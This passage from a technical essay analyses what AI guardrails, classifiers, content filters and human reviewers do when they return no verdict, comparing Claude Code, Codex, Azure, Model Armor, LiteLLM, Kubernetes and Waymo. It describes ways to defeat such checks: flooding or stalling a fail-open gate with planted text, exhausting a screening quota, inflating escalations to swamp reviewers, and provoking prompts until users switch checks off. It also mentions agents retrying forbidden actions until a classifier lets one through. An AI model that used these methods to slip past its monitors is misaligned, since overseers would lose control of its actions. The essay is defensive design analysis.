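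The choice of default also affects q. Attackers who learn that a gate fails open have a reason to flood it to get a forbidden action through. Records from when the gate failed closed can't show how many attackers would do this.

### A test with ten shopping tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested both blocking requests and letting them through when a gate could not answer, using a web agent and a shop containing planted text. The agent attempted the same ten tasks under four conditions. In two of them, checks timed out after 30 seconds.

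| Condition | Tasks completed | Timeouts reported |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 5 |
| Attack, timeouts allow the action | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, timeouts block the action | 3 of 10 | 34 |

When timeouts blocked actions, the agent lost 34 of its 55 proposed actions, or 62%. When timeouts allowed them, some actions ran unchecked.

Ten tasks are too few to show which default lets an agent finish more work. The agent completed six tasks under one default and three under the other, but if the defaults were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur about 37% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent did better than normal when timeouts allowed actions because it avoided the guardrail's false alarms. That is plausible, but the difference was only one task and could easily be chance.

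The count of blocked actions is better evidence, since those blocks follow directly from the slow checks. Still, some of the figures are puzzling. The results include five timeouts in the condition with no time limit. When timeouts blocked actions, the average delay per step was 57.5 seconds, although a 30-second limit should have kept each check shorter than that. Retries might explain the longer delay. The tasks were ordinary shopping, so the experiment gives some evidence of how much blocking disrupts ordinary tasks but can't measure the harm from letting dangerous actions through.

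### Does the defender lose either way?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whichever default the defender chooses. That is true if the attacker would be satisfied with either result, but many attackers want a particular one. Someone trying to get a forbidden payment through gains nothing if the gate blocks it, and a saboteur trying to stop the agent from working gains little if the gate lets requests through. Both defaults harm the defender in some way, but the defender can choose the less harmful one.

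They also assume a fixed rule that treats every action alike and makes the timeout final. Operators can change both. Cloudflare now uses the last working configuration when a new one fails. If that isn't possible, it chooses between failing open and failing closed for each kind of failure, depending on whether reduced service is better than none.

### Defaults that depend on the action

Under the decision rule, a gate can fail open for reading a public document, where H is small, and fail closed for deleting a customer database, where H is large. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that goes further and checks only irreversible tool calls.

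Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a finer scale, from R0 for tools that only read to R4, which includes sending information to outsiders because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. In their draft ratings of 536 tools, 62.1% were R0 and 21.5% were R4. Their software treats calls it doesn't recognise as R4 and, by default, asks for approval from R2 upwards.

Waghmare and Sufi applied this policy to recorded runs from two agent benchmarks. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 22%. If approvals stalled, an agent could in principle still make the other 78%. However, only 119 of those runs succeeded without a call that needed approval. Agents could do useful preparation during a stall, but they would finish few tasks.

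Deciding which actions are reversible is harder than it looks. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. A web request that only fetches a page can leak private data if the agent puts the data in the address. Waghmare and Sufi's software can therefore treat web requests as R4 once an agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. Undoing a change can also cause damage, since restoring an old copy of a file may erase a colleague's later work.

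Delayed execution lets an agent continue without making its work final. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes local changes in a temporary copy, keeps outgoing messages in an outbox, and releases them only after checking the task as a whole. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon caught every violation before it took effect, while methods adapted from existing defences caught 14.

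During a stall, an agent with such an outbox could draft an email and do other work while the email waited, but it would have to stop if it needed the reply. Chen and colleagues didn't test Cordon with an overloaded checker. *Parallax* (2026) also relies on undoing local changes, but recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system, so people have to handle some of the load.

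A gate can also switch to simpler rules that allow a short list of routine actions and block everything else. Reusing old verdicts is riskier. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of remembering the results of earlier checks, because a user's permissions may have changed since. For an AI gate, the context may have changed as well.

An operator can also let reversible actions run and review them afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a version of this called compromise recording, in which a system reliably records a breach instead of preventing it. If commanders know that a battle plan has leaked, for instance, they can make a new one. Computer systems rarely used this method, because a clever attacker could erase the record. An operator who relies on it needs logs that the agent can't alter.

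Reviewing items later also takes spare capacity. A gate that normally runs at 60% utilisation builds up 36 minutes of checking during an hour's outage. With 40% of its capacity free, it needs 90 minutes to clear that backlog. Items that timed out because of planted text would probably time out again, so the operator would need a different checker for those.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Massacci argues that fail-safe defaults depend on an unstated assumption that people use the system to obtain information. A user who is refused information is no worse off than before, but refusing someone control of a machine can be much worse because the machine may already be doing something dangerous.

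In Lappeenranta, Finland, an attack cut off a heating system's internet connection. The controllers kept rebooting to restore it until the heating shut down, leaving residents cold for a week. Massacci also cites the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which software acting on faulty sensor readings forced the aircraft into a dive despite the pilots' attempts to override it. In both cases the software's fallback or refusal was itself the danger, though neither involved a gate that had failed to return a verdict.

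The decision rule covers such cases if B can exceed H. Suppose a robot is crushing someone's hand and proposes to let go. If wrongly blocking the release does 10,000 units of harm and wrongly allowing it does 10, the threshold for blocking is about 99.9%, so the robot should let go unless the release is almost certain to be harmful.

Some robots can wait when a gate fails to answer. *AGM* (2026) describes one that pauses and retries when its checking service fails, with a time limit to break any deadlock. It never treats a failed query as a verdict. The researchers discarded test runs with such faults, so their results don't show how well waiting works.

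*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes that robots fail closed for ordinary actions but have a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping or releasing force, authorised in advance so that a stalled gate can't prevent them. Designers have to choose this set for each machine, since stopping may be safe for a delivery robot in a corridor but not for a car on a railway crossing, and stalled robotaxis can obstruct traffic. Chepuri and Srivastava also recognise that an attacker can trigger an emergency stop by feeding a robot false warnings. Even a physically safe stop can therefore be used to deny service.

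## What do deployed systems do when the checker returns no verdict?

Coding agents usually block an action when their checker returns no verdict, while the content filters in Microsoft's and Google's model services usually let the request through. This roughly fits the rule of comparing the harm from wrongly blocking with the harm from wrongly allowing, since a bad sentence usually can't do as much damage as a bad command, which can destroy a database. Companies change these defaults, sometimes within months.

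### How Claude Code treats a missing verdict

According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, Claude Code's auto mode applies the user's own rules first. Most file reads and most edits inside the project folder then go ahead unchecked, and the classifier checks nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests. If the classifier stalls, the agent can still read and edit code, but it may not be able to run the tests unless the user has a rule that allows that command. Anthropic advises users whose checks keep failing to continue with read-only tasks and return to the blocked action later.

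In many sessions, Anthropic's server reviews actions as part of the request that produces the agent's next step. If the server gives no verdict on an action in one of these sessions, Claude Code denies the action. In sessions the server doesn't review at all, Claude Code falls back on sending separate requests to the classifier.

A verdict can be missing for several reasons, and waiting helps with only some of them.

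| Cause | What Claude Code does | Does trying again help? |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is overloaded, rate-limited, too slow or unreachable | Denies the action and, where it can, names the reason | Usually, after a few seconds |
| The classifier's reply is cut short or unreadable | Denies the action | Usually, unless a proxy on the user's network keeps damaging replies |
| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation | Denies the action and tells the agent that this is no judgement on it | No, because the same text will set off the filter again |
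| The conversation is too long for the check | Tries to shorten the conversation | Only once the conversation is shorter |
| A hook (a script the user has installed) changes the action after the review | Denies the action, because the verdict covered a different one | Yes, if the hook leaves the new attempt alone |

When the classifier is overloaded, the agent receives a message that the named model is temporarily unavailable, with a reason such as "rate-limited" or "timed out" in brackets. In an interactive session, the user may see only a dim line saying that "auto mode's check had no usable answer", where earlier versions showed a red error. When the classifier's reply is unreadable or a safety filter refuses its request, Claude Code also leaves the action out of the list where users can review and approve recent blocks. People notice a fail-closed fault quickly only if the product makes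 it visible, and a dim line is fairly easy to miss.

In the safety-filter case, a filter screens requests before the classifier judges them, so text that looks dangerous to the filter can stop the classifier from judging a harmless command. Claude Code removes the contents of files and web pages from its classifier requests, which makes this hard to cause from a web page. The requests do include the user's messages, most of the agent's commands and CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions. Someone who could edit that file might be able to cause missing verdicts, though Anthropic reports no such attack.

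Ordinary faults have caused complete stalls. In Claude Code versions before 2.1.216, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action it needed to check until the token was refreshed. Claude Code now refreshes the token itself and retries once. On Amazon's cloud, a customer whose account lacks access to the classifier model gets the same denial on every attempt until an administrator grants access.

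### Ten responses without a verdict

Under server-side review, auto mode stops the agent's turn after ten responses in a row with no verdict. An interactive session shows a warning and waits for the user, whose next message restarts the count. An unattended run ends with an error. A subagent (a second agent that handles part of the task) stops early, and the main agent receives whatever the subagent had produced, with a note explaining why it stopped.

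Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code denied such actions immediately and never stopped the turn, so an agent could keep proposing commands to a checker that wasn't answering. The newer version pauses before some denials and tells the agent whether one retry could help. Retries affect the checker as well as the user, because they can sustain an overload when mρ is greater than 1, where m is the number of attempts per request and ρ is the utilisation. With one retry, the threshold is a utilisation of 0.5. If agents spent all ten responses on the same action, it would be 0.1.

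The stop doesn't satisfy the liveness property, because the legitimate command still hasn't run. It does limit how long an agent can keep trying without anyone finding out. A checker that answers occasionally is harder to deal with. One verdict presumably breaks the sequence of ten, so most of the work could be late without triggering the stop.

### Repeated blocks and unattended runs

Claude Code counts real blocks separately. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. Users can't change either limit. Refusals by the separate safety filter no longer count towards these limits. Before version 2.1.225 they did, and the agent received the same message as for a real block.

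Anthropic has changed what Claude Code does when it reaches the limit in an unattended run, where nobody is there to ask. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explained that Claude Code terminated the run. By November, Anthropic's documentation described a different rule, under which the action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

The newer rule lets the agent finish any work that doesn't depend on the blocked action. It also removes an easy form of denial of service, because an attacker who induced three false blocks in a row could end the whole run under the old rule. But the blocked action still runs only if the classifier allows a later attempt, so neither rule guarantees that every legitimate action eventually happens. The newer rule also drops the old guarantee that a run full of blocks would end. An unattended agent may spend hours on alternatives, each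 of which needs another check, or finish without doing the main thing its user wanted.

Continuing may also reduce safety. In March, Anthropic described the limit as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps pushing for something the user wouldn't want. Suppose the classifier wrongly allows 5% of attempts at a forbidden action, and each attempt is independent. An agent that must stop after three attempts has about a 14% chance of succeeding, compared with about 92% for one that can make 50 attempts. A classifier that blocks one version of a command will often block the next, so real attempts aren't independent and the true difference is probably smaller.

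### A report that arrives unchecked

Claude Code's auto mode fails open in one place. When a subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work before the main agent reads its report. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code still delivers the report, with an instruction to verify the work before acting on it.

Even when the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code delivers the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top. A stall therefore replaces a specific warning with a general note to verify. That is a fairly small loss, because the usual checks cover both the subagent's actions as it works and the main agent's later actions. The remaining danger is that a subagent misled by something it read will mislead the main agent, and a general note is a weak defence against that.

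### OpenAI's Codex

Codex also fails closed. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the automatic reviewer to March 2026 and shows a timeout leading to denial. The code change that introduced the reviewer, *Add guardian approval MVP*, also defaulted to denial when the reviewer failed to start, returned malformed output or hit any other error.

OpenAI's documentation for Codex separates timeouts from refusals. Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe, so the agent has no reason to replace a good command with a roundabout one. OpenAI put these rules on a dedicated documentation page on 11 May 2026, according to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026).

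Codex aborts the turn after repeated refusals. OpenAI says an agent might otherwise try to game the reviewer, a risk Claude Code accepts when it lets unattended runs continue. Codex resets its count of consecutive refusals after any other outcome. If that includes timeouts, an overloaded reviewer could keep resetting the count and let an agent make more attempts than the limit is meant to allow.

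A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. OpenAI sends the retry through the reviewer again with the user's approval attached, and the reviewer may still refuse. The override therefore doesn't help when the reviewer has stalled. The user would have to change Codex's settings so that a person approves actions again.

### Filters that let requests through

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs prompts and answers through classifiers that detect hateful, sexual or violent content and material about self-harm. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it. Microsoft's documentation described this behaviour in October 2024 (*Content filtering*) and again in April 2026 (*Content filtering overview*).

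When the filter doesn't run, the response still carries the ordinary success code, but it contains an error object recording the failure. Microsoft recommends that developers check for this object. An application that does can withhold the answer, which makes the system fail-closed at the developer's end, while one that checks only the success code will treat an unfiltered answer as filtered. A developer who checks for the object can still miss it by using the wrong field name, because the older documentation page calls the field "content_filter_result" and the newer one calls it "content_filter_results".

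Letting an unfiltered answer through is often reasonable for a writing assistant, where most answers are harmless and the user can ignore a bad one. It is riskier if the developer also relies on the filter's optional check for hostile instructions in documents and lets the model act on what it reads.

Google's Model Armor screens prompts and responses for its Gemini models. As of October 2026, Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says the platform skips the screening and continues if Model Armor isn't available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened text.

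Other failures have different results. A request fails if the customer has named a set of screening rules that doesn't exist in the region. If the customer has set Model Armor to block violations, the platform reports problems with permissions or quotas. A flood that exhausts a customer's quota therefore produces visible errors, while one that makes Model Armor itself fail lets text through unscreened.

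The quota may be the easier target. Google Cloud suggests that a customer expecting 500 users a minute, each needing two checks, request a quota of 1,200 to 1,300 checks a minute. Ordinary traffic would use 1,000 of those, so an attacker could use up the rest with 100 to 150 extra interactions a minute.

Skipped checks are also harder to spot on Model Armor than on Azure. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool company Promptfoo, warns that a normal reply doesn't prove any screening took place. It recommends turning on Google's logs and counting skipped checks separately from clean results.

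In at least one common arrangement, Amazon lets the developer decide what happens when the checker returns no verdict. As of 2025, an application could call Bedrock Guardrails separately from any model, through the ApplyGuardrail operation. If Amazon throttled the call or the service failed, the application received an error, and its own code determined whether the request went ahead. For answers that appear piece by piece, Bedrock also offered an asynchronous mode that showed users the text while the guardrail was still checking it. This removed the wait, but users could see some harmful text before the check finished.

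### One checker with two defaults

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that passes requests from applications to models from many companies. It can also use Model Armor, but by default it blocks a request when Model Armor returns an error, which is the opposite of the default on Google's own platform. The software that calls the checker, not the checker, therefore determines whether the system fails open or closed.

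LiteLLM also blocks attachments that Model Armor can't scan, including documents over 4 megabytes, damaged files, and links to files whose contents never pass through the gateway. Google's platform doesn't screen uploaded documents through its built-in connection to Model Armor, so a PDF that LiteLLM would block can reach the model unscanned.

Operators can loosen LiteLLM's rule in two ways. Setting "fail_on_error" to false lets unscannable attachments through. If an error occurs while Model Armor is scanning one attachment, LiteLLM then skips it and still scans the others. A narrower setting admits only attachments that arrive as links and continues to block when Model Armor fails. This suits an operator whose users routinely send links, because it doesn't give attackers a reason to overload the checker.

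### A stall caused by large pictures

A size limit protects a gate from items that take too long to check, but it leaves the gate with no verdict on anything over the limit. Amity, which supplies social features for other companies' apps, had this problem on 30 November 2026. In a status notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Delayed review of images by AI image moderation* (2026), Amity explained that the AI moderation system had a size limit and was holding oversized images instead of checking them. Most were high-resolution PNG files with transparent areas. The posts waited for review with the result "could not finish checking this image".

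Nothing in the notice suggests an attack, and Pingoru lists the incident as minor. The people affected had posted large pictures. Unlike an overload, this stall wouldn't clear when traffic fell, because the image would still be over the limit. Someone has to raise the limit, shrink the image or review it by hand. Shrinking it automatically takes little computing, but the software would then approve a slightly different picture from the one it publishes and could miss small details.

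### The same choice in Kubernetes

Engineers outside AI have had to make this choice explicitly for years. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across many machines. Its administrators can install an admission webhook, an outside service that must approve certain changes before Kubernetes accepts them. Most of these webhooks apply fixed rules, but they are still gates.

Each webhook has a failurePolicy setting with two values. "Fail" rejects a change when the webhook returns no usable answer, and "Ignore" lets it through. The default was "Ignore" in the early version of the interface and became "Fail" in the stable version, released in 2019. The stable version also shortened the default timeout from 30 seconds to 10.

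"Fail" can produce a deadlock. If every copy of the webhook crashes and Kubernetes needs the webhook's approval to start new copies, none can start because no webhook is running to approve them. Administrators avoid this by exempting the webhook's own programs from its checks. An AI gate needs a similar exemption if the agent that would repair it needs the gate's approval to do so.

### Defaults compared

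| System | Trigger | Default | Can the operator or user change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, November 2026 | No verdict on an action | Deny; with server-side review, stop after ten such responses in a row | They can change the checker or leave auto mode |
| Claude Code auto mode, November 2026 | Three blocks in a row or 20 in total | Ask the user; an unattended run continues without the action | Not the thresholds |
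| Claude Code subagent report, November 2026 | Classifier unavailable | Deliver with a note to verify the work | They can leave auto mode |
| Codex automatic review, spring 2026 | Timeout or failed review | Deny | They can send approvals to a person |
| Azure OpenAI content filter, April 2026 | Filter down or too slow | Allow, with an error recorded in the response | The application can withhold the answer |
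| Google's platform with Model Armor, October 2026 | Model Armor unreachable, faulty or missing from the region | Allow unscreened | The application can call Model Armor itself |
| Google's platform with Model Armor set to block, October 2026 | Quota or permission problem | Report an error | The customer can fix the permission or request more quota |
| Amazon's ApplyGuardrail, 2025 | Throttling or service failure | Return an error to the application | Yes, in the application's code |
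| LiteLLM with Model Armor, undated documentation | Scanning error or unscannable attachment | Block | Yes, with "fail_on_error" |
| Kubernetes admission webhook, stable version since 2019 | Timeout or failed call | Reject the change | Yes, with failurePolicy |
| Amity image moderation, 30 November 2026 | Image over the size limit | Hold for review | Not stated in the notice |

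## What happens when the overflow is sent to people?

Sending the overflow to people makes them the bottleneck, because they work far more slowly than software and extra reviewers are hard to find at short notice. An attacker then only has to get more items escalated as uncertain, which can take much less traffic than overloading the gate. Reviewers under pressure also tend to approve items they haven't properly checked, so a long queue can make a system less safe as well as slower.

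### A backlog behind a gate that works normally

Suppose a gate handles 1,000 items an hour and escalates 2% of them to human reviewers, who receive 20 items an hour and can clear 30. An attacker then raises the escalated share to 10%, perhaps with the junk that MITRE calls chaff data. The reviewers now receive 100 items an hour, so their backlog grows by 70 every hour. The gate still handles 1,000 items an hour, so an operator who watches only its speed won't notice the backlog.

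The reviewers fall behind once the escalated share passes 3%, so the attacker needs just over 10 extra escalations an hour, about 1% of the gate's traffic. After eight hours at 10%, 560 items are waiting, and a new one has almost 19 hours of work ahead of it. If the attack stops then, the reviewers need another 56 hours to catch up, because they have spare capacity for only 10 items an hour.

The attacker caused four fifths of the items in that queue, so reviewers who take items in order of arrival clear only about 6 of the 20 ordinary escalations each hour.

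A single reviewer could clear all 100 items in an hour by spending 36 seconds on each instead of two minutes. But a hurried reviewer can approve an item without checking it properly, whereas a guardrail that runs out of time may return no verdict.

### How carefully people check

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also tested people on commands it knew to be dangerous.

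A research vendor supplied 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, although approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

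The classifier blocked 937 commands, 800 of which testers approved. Testers blocked 6 commands that the classifier allowed. If the classifier had instead escalated the 937 commands to the testers, and they had answered as they did in the study, 800 would have run. A label saying that the classifier had flagged the command might have made the testers more careful.

The testers also got worse as they went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed level. An attacker who could trigger 50 harmless prompts first would benefit from this fatigue, but the chance of approval would rise only from about 83% to about 95%, because the testers approved most dangerous commands from the start.

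Anthropic was evaluating its own product, in the post that announced auto mode as the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than working developers, though knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw 50 prompts or whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If it wasn't, the fall to 5% may partly reflect the kind of person who clicks through 50 prompts. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably helped the classifier. In March, Anthropic had reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

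People did much better in an independent, preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When prompts asked about actions that went beyond the agent's task, participants in the group that relied on human approval let through 96 of 238 (40.3%). They blocked about 60%, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The experiments used different tasks and kinds of action, so neither figure is a general measure of how careful people are.

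One problem is that reviewing is rarely the user's only job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate. The prompts may also give them little to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code is in that file.

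Some users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions had gone through on automatic approval. Some of these users would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. An attacker who provokes enough prompts might therefore get a user to switch off the checks, which would also let later actions through.

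### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it should go. Waymo's cars in the city crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters analysis, describes cars stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on.

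Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a more detailed account. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and the cars managed well for several hours. At about 5 pm, their requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level. A car that has asked waits for an answer, so this gate was fail-closed, with people as the checkers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of those stops. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to be the number of stops.

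Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). One assistant for every 43 cars may be enough when cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons, but in the power cut they had the same difficulty at once. If all 829 cars had sent requests together, each assistant would have had about 12 to handle, even if the assistants had ignored every other city.

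A second queue formed at Waymo's hotline for emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls from the city's dispatchers, who spent most of the time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to an emergency, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, because halting new trips didn't clear the cars already in the road.

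The order in which staff answered requests may have mattered too. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the gridlock could require freeing particular cars first. Answering requests in order of arrival does not account for this.

### Reports to curl

Curl is an open-source program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, ended it on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he blamed worthless AI-written reports, along with worse work and bad faith from human reporters. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had fallen from over 15% to below 5% in 2025. Seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January 2026, and none identified a vulnerability (ITPro,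 *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, 2026).

These reports took little effort to write but a lot to check. According to Stenberg, each one occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for between half an hour and three hours apiece. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. At a confirmation rate of 5%, the team would spend 30 to 240 person-hours for every real vulnerability it found. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

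Fewer reports arrived in the weeks after the bounty ended, though Stenberg thought a simultaneous change of reporting platform might also have put people off. According to his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by April the junk had practically gone and 15–16% of reports were real vulnerabilities again, but reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. During one week in October the team received about 10 a day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

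A filter that removes junk does little against a flood of accurate reports. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argues that the project can't ignore accurate reports just because people used AI to find the flaws. These reports may even take longer to handle than junk, since somebody has to fix the flaw, trace its origin and write a public notice.

The curl team tried closing its queue and accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, recalls only one that arrived anyway, by private email. No emergency followed, although Stenberg couldn't yet rule out that attackers had benefited. Curl could take that risk because it rarely has serious flaws, and its last high-severity one dated from October 2023.

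In October the team began sorting reports by possible harm. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, asks reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly, where anyone can help assess and fix them, and to keep only more serious ones private. More than 90% of past submissions fell clearly below high severity, so most reports would leave the private queue. The total work stays the same, and attackers get slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before a fix reaches users.

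### Ways to protect the reviewers

More staff would help. After the San Francisco power cut, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that robotaxi companies should have backup remote operators for catastrophic failures. But handling the 100 escalations an hour in the earlier example would take more than three times the usual staff, and an attacker could then try to trigger 200 an hour.

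A cap on escalations keeps the queue short whatever the attacker does. With a cap of 25 an hour, the reviewers in the example would never fall far behind, but the gate would have to decide the other 75 items without them. The attacker's items would also fill most of the places, leaving about 5 an hour for ordinary items. Separate caps for each sender are fairer if the operator can tell senders apart. Curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time.

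Batching lets one decision settle many similar items. Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there don't need to send queries about dark signals, a Waymo manager explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the worked example, if the 80 extra escalations came from five planted texts and software grouped them by source, the reviewers would face 25 decisions an hour and could fully review every ordinary item. However, a mistake about a batch applies to everything in it, and an attacker can try to hide a harmful item among harmless ones that look similar.

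Approving an agent's plan is also a kind of batching, because one answer covers many later steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. They probably read plans more closely, though some may just want a different approach.

Rules that users write in advance reduce prompts even further, but they seem to protect less. Among the first 94 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those in the human-approval group. With so few people, the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points. Software that turns repeated approvals into rules would be riskier still, because those approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues.

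With sampling, the reviewers check 30 of each hour's 100 escalations, chosen at random, and the other 70 get a default answer at once. No backlog forms, and the random sample shows how much of the flow is junk, which could reveal the attack. But if the default is to allow, a single harmful item has a 70% chance of escaping review. The chance that five harmful items all escape is only 17%, so sampling works better against repeated attempts than against one disastrous command.

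Caps, sampling and queues that stay overloaded all leave some items unreviewed. The operator can set a deadline after which an unreviewed item leaves the queue with a default answer that depends on how reversible the action is. The default also has to work when hundreds of items receive it at once. For example, waiting is a cautious default for one driverless car at a junction where the traffic lights are out, but hundreds of waiting cars can trap an ambulance, so a car that gets no answer should pull out of traffic before it waits, if it can.

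## How well do rate limits and fair sharing protect a gate?

Rate limits and fair sharing protect a gate well against an attacker who floods it under one name. They do much less against an attacker who can easily get many names, and very little against one whose text reaches the gate through other people's agents. What a limit counts also matters, because a limit on the number of requests can let through enough slow items to stop everything.

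### How a token bucket works

Many services enforce rate limits with a method called a token bucket. Each sender has an imaginary bucket of credits. (Engineers call the credits tokens, but they have nothing to do with the tokens a language model reads.) The operator chooses a refill rate r and a burst size b, and the software then follows a few steps:

1. It starts the bucket full, with b credits.
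2. It adds r credits a second and discards any that would take the total above b.
3. When an item arrives, it deducts the item's price, which is one credit in the simplest version, and passes the item to the gate.
4. If the bucket holds too few credits, it refuses the item or holds it until the bucket has refilled.

In t seconds a sender can spend at most b credits held at the start and at most rt credits added since, so it can pass at most b + rt units. With r = 3 and b = 10, the sender can pass at most 190 items in a minute, and no more than 10 at the same instant.

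Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket for the Claude API. It warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, so a short burst can fail even if the sender stays below 60 for the minute.

Microsoft describes a simpler method for Azure OpenAI, a running count that resets to zero every minute. A sender can get two minutes' worth of work through in a few seconds by using the whole allowance just before the reset and again just after. A bucket with a small b prevents this.

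Rate limits and fair sharing restrict each sender but not the total. If 100 senders each have a full bucket of 10 credits, they can deliver 1,000 items at once, which is 20 seconds of work for a gate that checks 50 a second.

### What to count

A request limit counts every item equally, however long it takes to check. The gate described earlier needs 20 milliseconds for an ordinary item and one second for a hostile one. Under a limit of 60 requests a minute, a sender can use 1.2 seconds of checking time per minute with ordinary items, but all 60 seconds with hostile ones, which takes up the gate's full capacity. Gu and colleagues note that such attacks often pass filters based on request rates or input size, because each input looks normal.

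| What the operator counts | When the amount is known | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | On arrival | Any difference in the work per item |
| Input tokens | On arrival | Short text that causes a long analysis |
| Predicted cost | On arrival, as an estimate | Items that take more work than predicted |
| Actual cost | During or after the check | The first costly item, which the gate has already started |

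Input tokens are a better measure of workload for a classifier than for a gate that reasons, because a short planted text like Zhou and colleagues' can trigger a very long analysis.

Model providers often limit several things at once. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens. OpenAI's *Rate limits* explains that whichever limit a customer reaches first applies, so 20 tiny requests can exhaust a limit of 20 requests while using very little of a 150,000-token limit. Failed requests also count, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*. This discourages endless retries, but a legitimate program that keeps resending during an outage also uses up its allowance.

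Azure OpenAI bases its rate limit on an estimate of the tokens each request could use, counting the prompt and the longest reply the sender has allowed. Counting the longest possible reply is safe for the operator but wasteful. Suppose a verdict usually takes 200 tokens and the gate permits 4,000. A sender with an allowance of 20,000 tokens a minute could submit only five items a minute, which would normally use 1,000 tokens in total. The operator can reduce the waste by returning unused tokens to the sender's allowance when each check ends.

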